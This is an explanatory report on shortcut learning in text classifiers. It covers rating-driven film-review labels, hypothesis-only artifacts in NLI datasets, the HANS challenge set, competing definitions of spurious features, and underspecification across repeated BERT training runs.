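# Faithful decisions in language systems: shortcuts, accuracy and accountability

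## Shortcuts in language models: the background

A text classifier is a program that takes in a piece of writing and returns a label. A standard exercise is to label film reviews as "positive" or "negative". Many reviewers finish with a score, such as "7 out of 10", which nearly always determines the label. A classifier can therefore label most reviews correctly by using only the score and ignoring the rest of the text. But a person who asks why a review counts as positive expects to hear about the acting or the plot, and this classifier has no basis for labelling a review without a score.

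A rule of this kind is a shortcut, because it predicts the label on the usual test data but does not depend on what the task is about. At least one real classifier comes close to the score-reading one. Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, trained it on IMDB film reviews, starting from the language model RoBERTa-large, and it labelled 95.9% of test reviews correctly. They then searched for small edits that would flip its answers. One review praised a wartime film for its characters, acting and comic moments, and ended with "7/10". Changing that to "4/10" flipped the label to negative, although the praise was unchanged. The same pattern appeared across 902 reviews where a very small edit was enough to flip the label. Edits towards "negative" removed high scores far more often than chance would predict, and edits towards "positive"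 removed low ones. Words like "horrible" and "excellent" were also among those edited unusually often, so the classifier did use some of the prose. A classifier that uses only the score is therefore an idealisation, but not a far-fetched one.

The link between score and label is also unsurprising. The 2002 study *Thumbs up?* used film reviews partly because reviewers often give a rating that a machine can extract, so the reviews did not need labelling by hand. *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience* (2022) classes numeric ratings in IMDB reviews as spurious correlations. Not everybody would agree, since reviewers mean the ratings they write.

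A feature is any property of an input that the output can depend on, such as a word, a length or a meaning. A feature is intended if the people who set the task, or who are subject to its decisions, accept it as a reason for the answer. A model relies on a feature if changing the feature changes the output, as changing the 7 to a 4 did. In this report, a faithful decision is a prediction that relies on the intended features and not on shortcuts. Researchers mostly call this being "right for the right reasons" and keep the word "faithful" for explanations. A faithful explanation correctly represents how the model reached its output, so even an unfaithful decision can have one, such as "Positive, because of the 7".

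### What training and testing measure

Developers train a classifier on a large set of labelled examples. For each review $x_i$ with label $y_i$, the model computes a probability for every possible label, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers $\theta$ to bring down the average loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

The loss is low when a model assigns high probabilities to the correct labels. The formula uses only inputs and labels, so two models that assign the same probabilities have the same loss, whether they base those probabilities on the score or on the prose.

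Developers usually hold back a random part of the same collection as a test set. A model that has only memorised its training reviews will fail on these new ones. But the test won't expose a model that relies on the scores, because a random split leaves scores correlated with labels in both parts.

Suppose the shortcut and the intended rule give different labels on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the reviews from some source. Their accuracies on that source differ by at most $\varepsilon$, because they score the same on every review where they agree. When $\varepsilon$ is small, accuracy hardly separates them, and a bigger test set from the same source only measures the small gap more precisely. To tell them apart, somebody has to find or write cases where the two rules disagree.

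### Sentence pairs with half the question missing

Researchers learned how common the problem was through natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another, the hypothesis. For example, "Two dogs are running through a field" entails that there are animals outdoors, is neutral on whether the dogs are after a stick, and contradicts the claim that they are sitting on a couch.

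Two large datasets dominated the field. For SNLI, the Stanford dataset, crowd workers read an image caption and wrote three hypotheses: one that was definitely true given the caption, one that might be true and one that was definitely not true. MultiNLI, or MNLI, extended the method to fiction, letters, telephone speech and other genres. Since the label describes a relation between two sentences, a program given only the hypothesis should do little better than one that always guesses the most common label.

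In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) gave the hypotheses alone to fastText, a simple classifier that uses single words and word pairs. It scored 67.0% on SNLI, where always choosing the most common label scores 34.3%. On MNLI's two test sets it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

The clues came from how people write under time pressure. Workers who needed a false sentence often added a negation, so "nobody", "no" and "never" were associated with contradiction. For a true sentence they used vaguer words, such as "animal" for a dog, and for a neutral one they added a purpose or a cause. "Cat" signalled contradiction, probably because so many of the photographs showed dogs. Length was also a clue, since neutral hypotheses tended to be long. Gururangan and colleagues suspect that the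 example of dogs in a field, which SNLI's workers read in their instructions, primed some of these habits. There were many clues, but most were rare, so no single word revealed the labels for much of the dataset.

In the same year, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran a neural version of the test on ten datasets. On six of them, their model beat a baseline that always guesses the most common label. It reached 69.0% on SNLI and about 55% on MNLI, and on one dataset it passed the best published result for systems that saw both sentences. It did no better than the baseline on the other four, so the flaw comes from particular ways of making data, not from the task. The largest relative gains came on SNLI and MNLI, the two datasets whose hypotheses were written by people asked to produce them.

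A hypothesis-only score shows that a dataset contains a shortcut, but not that a model given both sentences takes it. Gururangan and colleagues split the test sets into examples that the hypothesis-only classifier got right ("Easy") and those it got wrong ("Hard"). The best of three full NLI models scored 93.4% on the Easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the Hard part. The researchers concluded that such models rely heavily on the clues. The drop supports this, but 72.7% is still far above the one in three expected from guessing, so the models were getting some information from the premise. The Hard examples may also be harder for other reasons.

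The clues have persisted. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) used adversarially collected examples, and hypothesis-only models did poorly on them, although in the later rounds a full RoBERTa model was not much better. Using a language model to write the examples did not help. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) trained hypothesis-only classifiers on SNLI and tested them on examples that GPT-4 had generated. Accuracy was 82% for a simple word-based model and 88% for a neural one, compared with 64% and 72% on SNLI itself. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), the top signs of contradiction for a hypothesis-only model were still "not", "nobody", "no" and "never".

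### HANS: a test where word overlap misleads

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, tested the trained models directly. They guessed at three shortcuts a model might pick up from MNLI, each a special case of the one before:

- Lexical overlap: the premise entails any hypothesis made up of its own words.
- Subsequence: the premise entails any unbroken run of its words.
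- Constituent: the premise entails any complete grammatical unit inside it.

All three shortcuts often give the right answer. However, a model that relies on word overlap will wrongly answer that "The judge called the lawyer" entails "The lawyer called the judge".

Their dataset, HANS, is a challenge set, built to include examples on which the suspected shortcuts give the wrong answer. For each shortcut, they wrote five sentence templates where it succeeds and five where it fails, then generated 1,000 examples from each template, for a total of 30,000. They chose words that would make every sentence plausible, so that a model could not reject a hypothesis just for being odd. Where a template depended on a particular use of a verb, they chose only verbs that appear in MNLI with that use at least 50 times. HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so guessing gets 50%.

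McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI. DA treats a sentence as an unordered bag of words, ESIM processes the words in sequence, SPINN works from a parse tree, and BERT is a pretrained language model that was then among the best available. All four scored at least 93% on examples where the shortcuts give the right answer. Their accuracy on examples where the shortcuts fail was as follows.

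| Model | MNLI test set | Overlap misleads | Subsequence misleads | Constituent misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM | 77% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

These scores are informative because they are far below the roughly 50% that guessing would produce. A model that scores 2% is consistently applying a wrong rule.

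Difficulty alone probably does not explain the models' errors on HANS. Crowd workers did find HANS harder than MNLI, on which they scored 92% in an earlier study. They scored 76% on HANS, even after McCoy and colleagues discarded about half of the participants for failing simple control questions. Three linguists averaged 97%. But the crowd workers were about equally accurate where the answer was entailment (75%) and where it was not (77%), whereas the models' errors were almost all on the non-entailment examples.

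### Where shortcuts sit among decision rules

By 2020 there were enough cases of this sort, from several branches of machine learning, for Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, to propose a common scheme. They sort the rules a model could follow into nested sets, each smaller than the last. Applied to film reviews, it runs like this:

1. All possible rules, including useless ones. Calling a review positive whenever it contains the letter "e" is a rule.
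2. Rules that fit the training data. Some of these are pure memorisation and fail on any new review.
3. Rules that also pass a test drawn from the same source. The score-reader is here, together with the rule people wanted.
4. The intended rule, which keeps working when the data change in ways that do not matter to the task.

Shortcuts are rules that work on the training data and on test data from the same distribution, but fail on data that differ. To illustrate, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network could separate them perfectly by shape, by number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or by position. It learned to use position. When the researchers put the shapes in new places, it did no better than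 guessing.

Nothing in the training pictures marks shape as the right answer. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that the intended rule is "in the eye of the beholder", even if people usually have firm expectations. They identify a shortcut by its failure on changed data, which is one of several definitions in use.

### Why training favours shortcuts

A model tends to rely on a shortcut when the shortcut is sufficient for low error, available in most examples and easy to extract from the input.

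First, low error leaves little pressure on the model to change. Under the loss given above, an example's pressure on the model's output is proportional to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives to the correct label. Once the score alone has brought $p$ close to 1 on most reviews, those reviews exert almost no further pressure, and the model can leave their prose unused. Geirhos and colleagues likewise say that the standard loss encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor.

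The remaining pressure against the shortcut comes from the examples where it fails, and there may be few. In MNLI's training data, McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 cases that support the lexical overlap rule and 261 that contradict it. For the subsequence rule the counts were 1,274 and 72, and for the constituent rule 1,004 and 58. Even the 261 are weaker evidence than they look, because 133 of them have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis. A model can fit those by learning a second shortcut about negation while keeping the first.

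BERT probably had the capacity to do better on HANS. Earlier tests had found it good at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires some ability to identify who does what, but it scored 0% on HANS examples that swapped subject and object. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples to MNLI, about 8% of its size, BERT's accuracy on HANS rose to 100% in every category and its MNLI score barely changed. Some of that gain may come from memorised templates, since results were mixed on sentence types that they had kept out of the added data. Architecture also matters. SPINN, which uses parse trees, did somewhat better than DA and ESIM after training on the same data, and Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same pattern detectors everywhere in an image, could not have learned the position rule for stars and moons.

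The best evidence on ease of extraction comes from question answering. In *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022) trained BERT and RoBERTa on questions that several shortcuts could answer, then tested them on questions where only one still worked. Because every shortcut was available in every training example, any difference in performance between shortcuts had to come from how easily a model learns each one.

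When the task was to pick the answer out of a passage, the models relied most on position, taking the answer from the first sentence. They relied less on finding the sentence that shares the longest run of words with the question, or on finding the only name or date of the right type. The preference for position formed within the first several hundred training steps. In multiple-choice questions, the models relied most on a link between a single word in an option and that option being correct, though early in training they relied more on overlap with the passage. In both tasks, they learned a mixture of shortcuts rather than only one.

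Shinoda and colleagues also measured how easy each shortcut is to learn, using minimum description length. They trained a model on growing portions of the data, had it predict the answers in each new portion from the earlier ones, and added up $-\log_2 p$ for the correct answers. A low total means that the model learned quickly. For BERT on NaturalQuestions, a set of real search queries, the total was 6.3 kilobits when only the position shortcut worked, and about 12 when only one of the other two did. The measure does not always match the models' behaviour, since for RoBERTa on another dataset, SQuAD, it ranked word matching as easier than position.

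The evidence is divided on whether easier shortcuts are harder to get rid of. Shinoda and colleagues varied the share of training examples on which a shortcut fails, and looked for the point where a model did equally well with and without it. That took 70% of the examples for answer position, 80% for the give-away word and 90% for overlap, while for word matching and answer type the gap in performance hardly ever closed. So the easier shortcuts needed fewer counterexamples. Shinoda and colleagues cite 2021 experiments on simple grammatical tasks in support, but in those experiments Lovering and colleagues found that the easier a cue is to extract, the more counterexamples it takes to reach low error where the cue fails. The two studies used different tasks and measures, which may explain the disagreement. So far, the ease of a shortcut is a fair guide to whether a model will pick it up, but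 a poor guide to how much data it takes to remove it.

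## When a predictive feature counts as a shortcut

Researchers disagree about how to tell a shortcut from a legitimate clue. According to *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026), the field still has no unified formal definition of a shortcut feature. Statistical definitions depend on how often a feature occurs with a label, causal definitions on whether changing the feature would change the correct label, and normative definitions on how the model's rule compares with the one people wanted.

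For a stray punctuation mark, all of these give the same verdict. The following cases are harder:

- the word "not" in an NLI hypothesis, which often goes with contradiction
- a numeric rating in a film review
- an identity word, such as the name of a religion, in an online comment that a classifier must label toxic or harmless
- an actor's name in a film review

### Spurious correlations, confounders and Clever Hans

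Much of the disagreement is about terminology. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, distinguishes the terms using the example of a program that separates photographs of waterbirds and landbirds. Waterbirds usually appear in front of water, so the background predicts the label. This is a spurious correlation, and it exists in the data whether or not any model uses it. It becomes a shortcut only when a model bases its decisions on the background. Similarly, the odds of contradiction in MNLI are 2.86 times as high when "never" is present as when it is not. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) points out that only a separate test can show whether a BERT model relies on the word.

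Taking a shortcut is also called "Clever Hans behaviour", after a horse that seemed to understand human language but was reading the faces of the people who questioned him. He failed when he could not see them. In causal inference, a "confounder" is a common cause. For example, a bird's anatomy determines both where it lives and whether it counts as a waterbird, which produces the correlation between background and label. Many machine learning papers loosely call the background itself a confounder, which the survey advises against.

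The survey also separates correlations by origin. The correlation between waterbirds and water is "world-induced", because waterbirds spend more time near water. If one photographer took and signed all the waterbird pictures, the link between signature and label would be "sampling-induced", because it would come from how the data was collected. The link between "not" and contradiction is largely sampling-induced, since *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) notes that it is absent from text produced under more natural conditions. The correlation between an actor's name and a film's quality is more likely to be world-induced, since some actors appear in better films than others.

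### The statistical definition: no single word should give the answer

In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) give the strictest statistical definition of a shortcut. They argue that in a language understanding task, every correlation between a single simple feature and a label is spurious. They define a competency problem as a task where each label is equally likely given any one feature, so $p(y \mid x_i)$ is uniform and information about the label has to come from how features combine. Their main example is the word "amazing", which can appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence, so a competent reader would not judge a review by that word alone.

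They test for departures from this condition one word at a time. Let $n$ be the number of times a word occurs, $\hat p$ the share of those occurrences that have a particular label, and $p_0$ the share expected if the word were uninformative. Then

$$z = \frac{\hat p - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

Suppose a word occurs in 500 NLI examples and half of them are contradictions. With three equally common labels, $p_0 = 1/3$, so

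$$z = \frac{0.500 - 0.333}{\sqrt{0.333 \times 0.667 / 500}} \approx \frac{0.167}{0.0211} \approx 7.9$$

SNLI has about 28,000 different words, and testing each one at the 1% level would produce about 280 false alarms. Gardner and colleagues therefore use a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 1% by the number of words and raises the threshold to a $z$ of about 5. The word in the example passes easily, but a word with the same 50% share and only 50 occurrences has a $z$ of 2.5 and fails. A word with 100,000 occurrences passes with a share of only 34.1%.

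So $z$ measures the strength of the evidence for a correlation, and a very weak clue can have a high value. In SNLI, the words with the highest $z$ for the neutral label were "for" and "to", which fits the earlier finding that crowd workers made sentences neutral by adding a purpose. Rankings that use only the strength of a correlation miss such words, which may still matter. Gardner and colleagues gave single words as input to a model trained on SNLI. A label's predicted probability was 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the 50 words with the highest $z$ for that label than for the 50 with the lowest. One-word inputs are very unnatural, as the researchers acknowledge, so the effect in real sentences may differ.

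They also explain why more data does not help. If a person draws from a balanced supply of positive and negative examples, and discards each negative example containing "amazing" with probability $r$, the positive share among the remaining "amazing" examples is $1/(2-r)$. When $r$ is one half, the share is two thirds however many examples the person collects, and a larger dataset only makes the imbalance easier to detect.

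One objection is that some words do carry information about the label. "Amazing" means something good, so a reader who sees only that word is right to guess that the review is positive. Gardner and colleagues accept that this correlation is useful for classifying real reviews accurately, but they call it a red herring for anyone who wants to know whether a machine understands how language expresses sentiment. Their definition therefore suits a test of linguistic competence better than a working classifier.

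Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) take the objection further in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*. Most text leaves a lot unsaid, and readers fill the gaps with default assumptions, such as that people are happy to receive a gift. These assumptions are sometimes wrong, but a reader without them would understand very little.

They also show that applying the condition only to single words is arbitrary. Suppose a training set has four examples, with "very good" and "not bad" labelled positive and "very bad" and "not good" labelled negative. Each of the four words occurs once with each label, so the set meets the competency condition. A model can still memorise the pairs without learning what "not" does, and it will then get "not very good" wrong because it has learned that "very good" is positive. But if word pairs must also be uninformative, these examples contain no pattern to learn.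 Extending the condition to combinations as long as the longest document leaves nothing to learn in any dataset.

Gardner and colleagues also applied the test to sentences where a phrase could attach to a verb or a noun, as in eating spaghetti "with forks" or "with meatballs". Some word combinations nearly always had the same label. One was "have" followed by "of", but they do not count it as an artifact because "of" attaches to "have" only in archaic or idiosyncratic phrases. This exception rests on a judgement about English grammar that could not be derived from any value of $z$.

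All four hard cases are spurious by this definition wherever the correlation is strong enough to detect. The definition gives no reason to worry more about an identity word in a toxicity filter than about "amazing" in a review.

### The causal definition: change the feature and see what should follow

Swapping one actor's name for another leaves a reviewer's opinion of the film as it was, while swapping "amazing" for "dreadful" usually does not. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, build a definition on this difference. Let $Z$ be something that should not affect the prediction, such as a film's genre, and let $X(z)$ be the text as it would have been had $Z$ taken the value $z$, with everything else fixed. A classifier $f$ is counterfactually invariant to $Z$ if

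$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z'$$

In their example, a model that predicts a film's star rating from a review isn't invariant to genre, because its prediction changes when "Hugh Grant", a romantic lead, replaces "Adam Sandler", a comedy actor.

Such a model can still be accurate, because genre and rating may go together for reasons unrelated to the review's verdict. One reason is confounding, as when fans of romantic comedies give every film higher marks than horror fans do. Another is selection. If a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and only excellent horror films attract that many, horror will look better in the data than it is. Both patterns can change when the audience or the selection rule changes, and a model that depends on them will then make mistakes even though the reviews mean the same thing as before.

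The identity word fits this definition well. If a comment is equally insulting whichever religion it names, the classifier's output should not depend on the name. Veitch and colleagues note that when $Z$ is a protected attribute such as race or sex, counterfactual invariance is the same as counterfactual fairness, an established standard in work on discrimination. Whether a comment is equally insulting needs checking, however, because some remarks are abusive about one group and harmless about another, and the correct label for those remarks does depend on the word.

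Ordinary data cannot confirm that a classifier is invariant, because it never includes the same comment written about two groups with all else equal. It can only show whether the classifier produces the patterns that an invariant one must produce, and which patterns those are depends on assumptions about how the data arose. If annotators decide the label by reading the text, and a common cause links group and label, an invariant classifier must flag the same proportion of comments about each group. If the label comes first and shapes the text, the classifier must instead flag toxic comments at the same rate for every group, and harmless comments at the same rate for every group. These requirements generally conflict. If comments about one group are toxic more often, a classifier that never errs will meet the second requirement and violate the first.

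The numeric rating is a harder case. Suppose the label stands for the reviewer's opinion. That opinion produced both the "7/10" and the praise, so it doesn't change if somebody later replaces the 7 with a 4 or edits the praise. Suppose instead that the label is whatever a reader concludes from the review. Then the number and the prose are both evidence, and changing either may properly change the label. Neither account gives a causal reason to accept the prose and reject the number. According to the survey, predicting a cause from its effect works until somebody interferes with the effect, but that risk applies to every sentence in the review as well as to the number.

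### Features that are necessary but not sufficient

The word "not" fails the test of invariance because the correct label often depends on it. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) gives the example of a premise stating that a differential compounds to a hefty sum over time. The hypothesis that it "will not grow" contradicts the premise. Without the "not", the contradiction disappears, so a model that ignored the word could not do the task.

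They separate two questions about a feature. How likely is the correct label to change if the feature goes? And how likely is the feature to produce the label if somebody adds it to an example? Write $Y(X_i = x_i)$ for the label an example would have if feature $i$ had the value $x_i$. The probabilities of necessity (PN) and sufficiency (PS) for a label $y$ are then

$$\mathrm{PN} = P\big(Y(X_i \neq x_i) \neq y \,\big|\, X_i = x_i,\; Y = y\big)$$

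$$\mathrm{PS} = P\big(Y(X_i = x_i) = y \,\big|\, X_i \neq x_i,\; Y \neq y\big)$$

with both averaged over the contexts in which the feature occurs. A film title such as "Titanic" has almost no necessity or sufficiency for the sentiment of a review, and the same goes for an actor's name. "Not" has high necessity for contradiction and low sufficiency. So does word overlap for entailment, since replacing a shared word usually breaks the entailment, while plenty of sentences with the same words don't follow from each other.

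Context can change these values in individual cases. When the premise describes a happy woman and the hypothesis has her angrily remarking that something will not work, "not" is unnecessary because "angrily" is enough for a contradiction. In a review that places a film on a similar level to "Titanic", the title conveys the reviewer's verdict.

Joshi and colleagues define the spuriousness of a feature as $1 - \mathrm{PS}$. They admit that this may be too strict, because context can modify the effect of almost any feature in language, which would make almost all features spurious to some degree. Their distinction between irrelevant and necessary spurious features is more useful. A model should not rely at all on an irrelevant feature, such as an actor's name, but it needs a necessary one, such as "not", and goes wrong only when it ignores the words that feature combines with.

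This makes it harder to say when a model has gone wrong. Changing an actor's name is a direct check because the prediction should stay the same, but removing "not" proves little because the prediction often should change. Another approach is to keep the feature fixed and vary the rest, as HANS does with word overlap, but that makes the examples difficult in new ways. Joshi and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on MNLI and tested it on non-entailment pairs with high overlap. It scored 56.2% on pairs from HANS and 93.6% on pairs from MNLI, while BERT-base scored 12.9% and 82.5%. HANS uses constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as certain passives, so some of the failures on HANS may come from unfamiliar grammar rather than a fixed rule about overlap.

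### Why the statistical and causal definitions come apart

*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) shows with a toy grammar that a feature can be uninformative and still affect the correct label, or be informative and have no effect on it. Each sentence in the grammar has a food, a verb phrase that may be negated, and an adjective, as in "the pizza wasn't delicious".

Suppose reviewers tend to like pizza and dislike sushi. The grammar produces positive pizza sentences and negative sushi sentences with probability $(1+\alpha)/4$ each, and the two opposite combinations with probability $(1-\alpha)/4$ each. The chance that a pizza sentence is positive is then $(1+\alpha)/2$. If $\alpha$ is 0.6, this chance is 80%, so the word "pizza" helps predict sentiment. Yet swapping "pizza" for "sushi" in any given sentence leaves its sentiment unchanged. The correlation is spurious, and it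 would reverse among reviewers who tend to like sushi and dislike pizza.

The opposite case arises in an unusual dataset where half of the positive sentences have the form "was delicious" and half have the form "wasn't disappointing". The negative ones are split evenly between "was disappointing" and "wasn't delicious". "Delicious" and "wasn't" each appear equally often with both labels, so neither word is informative by itself, but changing either one reverses the sentiment. The dataset satisfies Gardner and colleagues' condition, yet a model must rely on both the verb and the adjective to label it correctly.

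Real data is rarely so balanced. If 90% of positive and 90% of negative sentences contain no negation, "delicious" appears with a positive label 90% of the time, and that correlation doesn't look like bias. Eisenstein concludes that the correlations most worth removing are those where a feature predicts the label even though changing the feature would not change the label. His example is an actor's name in a film review. Changing the name should not change the sentiment, but the two may still be correlated.

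But neither approach explains the original worry about negation. Researchers worried when they found that "not" predicted contradiction, but few worry that "delicious" predicts praise. In the toy grammar, the two kinds of word have the same status, since both can be informative and both affect the label. Eisenstein says that treating negation differently needs further justification. He argues more generally that spuriousness can't be meaningfully defined without knowledge of the task.

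### The normative definition: departure from what people intended

On the normative view, a shortcut is a rule that differs from the intended one. Similarly, *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* defines a spurious correlation as any correlation, however strong, between the label and a feature that is not relevant to solving the task in the intended way. Another survey, *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), defines a spurious attribute as one that does not predict the label. *Navigating Shortcuts* rejects this definition because even a perfect correlation can be spurious. For example, if every waterbird photograph had a signature and no landbird photograph did, the signature would predict the label perfectly but still be spurious.

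The same data can therefore contain different shortcuts for different tasks. If the task is to classify birds by habitat, the background is the relevant feature and the bird's anatomy is the spurious one, even if the pictures and labels stay the same. Nobody could work out which task was intended by analysing the pictures alone.

The same is true of film reviews. A "7/10" is an excellent feature for a website that only wants to sort reviews into good and bad, but a model that reads only the number is useless to a studio that wants to learn what audiences liked. An actor's name is a reasonable feature for forecasting how a film will do, but not for judging what a reviewer thought. Veitch and colleagues say much the same about genre, which a model may or may not be allowed to use to predict sentiment, depending on the application. So the causal definition relies from the start on a normative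 choice about what goes into $Z$.

*The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) begins with a review of 65 papers on the subject, very few of which used causal theory. It identifies four other grounds on which researchers object to a correlation: it is irrelevant to the task, it fails on new data, a person would not use it, or it does social harm. These grounds can conflict. A person skimming reviews would use the rating, but a model that uses only the rating fails on reviews without one. An identity word might predict toxicity on every new batch of comments, because some groups attract more abuse, but relying on it could still do harm by getting innocent remarks about those groups removed.

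The normative definition has the weakness that somebody must state the intention. Geirhos and colleagues observe that the intended solution to a complex problem is mostly impossible to formalise, which is why people train models on examples. But a partial statement is often enough. A developer who can't write down how to recognise toxicity can still say that the name of a religion should not determine whether a text is judged toxic. People may also disagree about what is intended, and whose view should prevail is a separate question.

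The table applies the three definitions to the four cases.

| Feature | Statistical | Causal | Normative |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Not" in NLI | Spurious | Necessary but not sufficient, so a model should use it together with its context | A shortcut if the model ignores the premise |
| Rating in a review | Spurious | No ground for treating it differently from the prose | Depends on why somebody wants the label |
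| Identity word in a comment | Spurious if it correlates with toxicity | Spurious where changing the group leaves the toxicity unchanged | A shortcut if group membership is no reason to remove a comment |
| Actor's name in a review | Spurious if it correlates with sentiment | Spurious, except where the name itself expresses the verdict | A shortcut for reading opinions, acceptable for some forecasts |
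| What the definition needs | Labelled data and a list of features to count | An account of how text and label arise, and a choice of what should not matter | A statement of which features are acceptable reasons |

The idea of a faithful decision depends on intended features, so it is based on the normative definition. The other two definitions are still useful, because a $z$ test can search 28,000 words for candidates that no one would have thought to list, and a causal analysis shows whether a model should ignore a candidate or use it in combination with other words. But neither method can show that a rating is a poor reason for calling a review positive.

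## Accuracy, faithful explanations and faithful decisions

Researchers usually report a language model's accuracy, the share of examples in a test set that it labels correctly. Some also report robustness, how well the model keeps its accuracy after a particular change to the inputs, such as added spelling mistakes or reviews from a different website. Others report calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. When a well-calibrated model gives answers an 80% probability of being correct, about 80% of them are correct.

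None of these scores shows which features a prediction relies on, so none of them measures faithful decisions.

### Two review classifiers with invented numbers

Suppose a test set has 1,000 film reviews, half of them positive, and every review ends with a rating. The rating matches the sentiment in 950 reviews but not in the other 50, perhaps because those reviewers took 1 to be the top mark. Suppose the labels are for a film studio, so the prose is the intended feature and the rating is a shortcut.

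Model A uses only the rating and gets 95% of 1,000 reviews right. Model B uses only the prose and gets 92% right, because it sometimes misreads sarcasm. A developer who chooses by accuracy will choose A. Since A makes 50 mistakes and B makes 80, they give the same label on at least 870 reviews, and the developer can't tell the models apart by their answers on those.

If we reverse every rating, so that 9 out of 10 becomes 2 out of 10, but keep the prose and the correct labels the same, Model A's accuracy falls to 5%. It is now right only on the 50 reviews whose ratings were misleading before. Model B stays at 92% because it doesn't use the ratings.

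The reversal also affects calibration. If A reports 95% confidence on every review, it is perfectly calibrated on the original set and overconfident by 90 percentage points on the reversed one. But A is robust to other changes, such as a move to another website whose ratings are just as reliable, where it would still score 95%.

The table lists four more invented classifiers, each with only one of the four properties. Here a classifier counts as robust if neither reversed ratings nor typing errors lower its accuracy.

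| Only property that holds | Classifier |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Uses only the rating and is right 95% of the time, but reports 60% confidence |
| Robustness | Labels every review positive with 99% confidence |
| Calibration | Uses only the rating, on a website where 60% of ratings match the sentiment, and reports 60% confidence |
| Faithful decisions | Uses only the prose, is right 70% of the time, reports 99% confidence and does much worse when there are typing errors |

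### One hundred BERTs

Model A and Model B differ in accuracy, but models can also follow different rules and have almost the same accuracy. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) showed this in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* by training BERT on MNLI 100 times. Every run started from the same pretrained weights and used the same examples. Only the order of the examples and the random starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT differed.

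On MNLI's development set, which no run had trained on, all 100 runs were between 83.6% and 84.8% accurate. On average, two runs gave the same label on 93.1% of examples. Of the 9,815 examples, 6,526 were labeled correctly in every run and 526 were labeled incorrectly in every run.

The researchers then tested the runs on the HANS challenge set. Scores varied most on the pairs where word overlap is misleading. Guessing would score 50% on these pairs.

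| Type of example | Lowest run | Mean | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Prepositional phrase | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Relative clause | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| Conjunction | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Passive | 0% | 1% | 4% |
| All five types | 5% | 28% | 55% |

A run that scores 0% on swapped subjects and objects treats word overlap as proof of entailment every time, while a run that scores 66% still gets a third of these very simple sentences wrong. The runs therefore rely on the shortcut to different degrees, but even the best is far from making consistently faithful decisions. Chance differences between runs don't explain every failure, since scores on the other main categories of HANS were fairly stable and all 100 runs failed on passives.

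McCoy and colleagues suggest that training has many equally good end points and that small random differences decide which one a run reaches. A later study by Juneja and colleagues (2022), as described in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), is consistent with this. They sorted the same 100 models by whether a path of low loss connects their weights, and the resulting groups were essentially the same as those from sorting by word-overlap score. The models that made some use of syntax were in one low-loss region, and those that treated a sentence more like a bag of words were in another.

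### Underspecification

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes this problem in general terms. Many models may come close to the lowest possible loss on new examples from the same source as the training data. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many of these models, even with the architecture and training data fixed. One of them may make faithful decisions, but selecting only for low loss does not favor that model over one that uses a shortcut.

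D'Amour and colleagues contrast this with what they call a structural failure, where using the shortcut improves accuracy on the data. Their example is a program that diagnosed skin cancer from photographs and relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks reflected the doctors' judgement, some of which may have rested on information outside the picture, so the most accurate model on that data had to use them. In a structural failure, two models trained the same way should show the same defect. When otherwise identical runs behave differently, as the 100 BERTs did, the data do not determine which rule a model learns.

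The distinction affects how much accuracy developers lose by making a decision faithful. In the invented example, where the rating is a better guide than the prose model, replacing A with B loses three points of accuracy. Under underspecification there may be no loss, because a model with the wanted behaviour is already among the near-best ones and developers only need a further criterion to select it. D'Amour and colleagues give preliminary evidence from a system that predicts kidney injury from hospital records. Their models relied to varying degrees on the time of day recorded for each medical test. A model trained without the time stamps predicted equally well on the usual test data.

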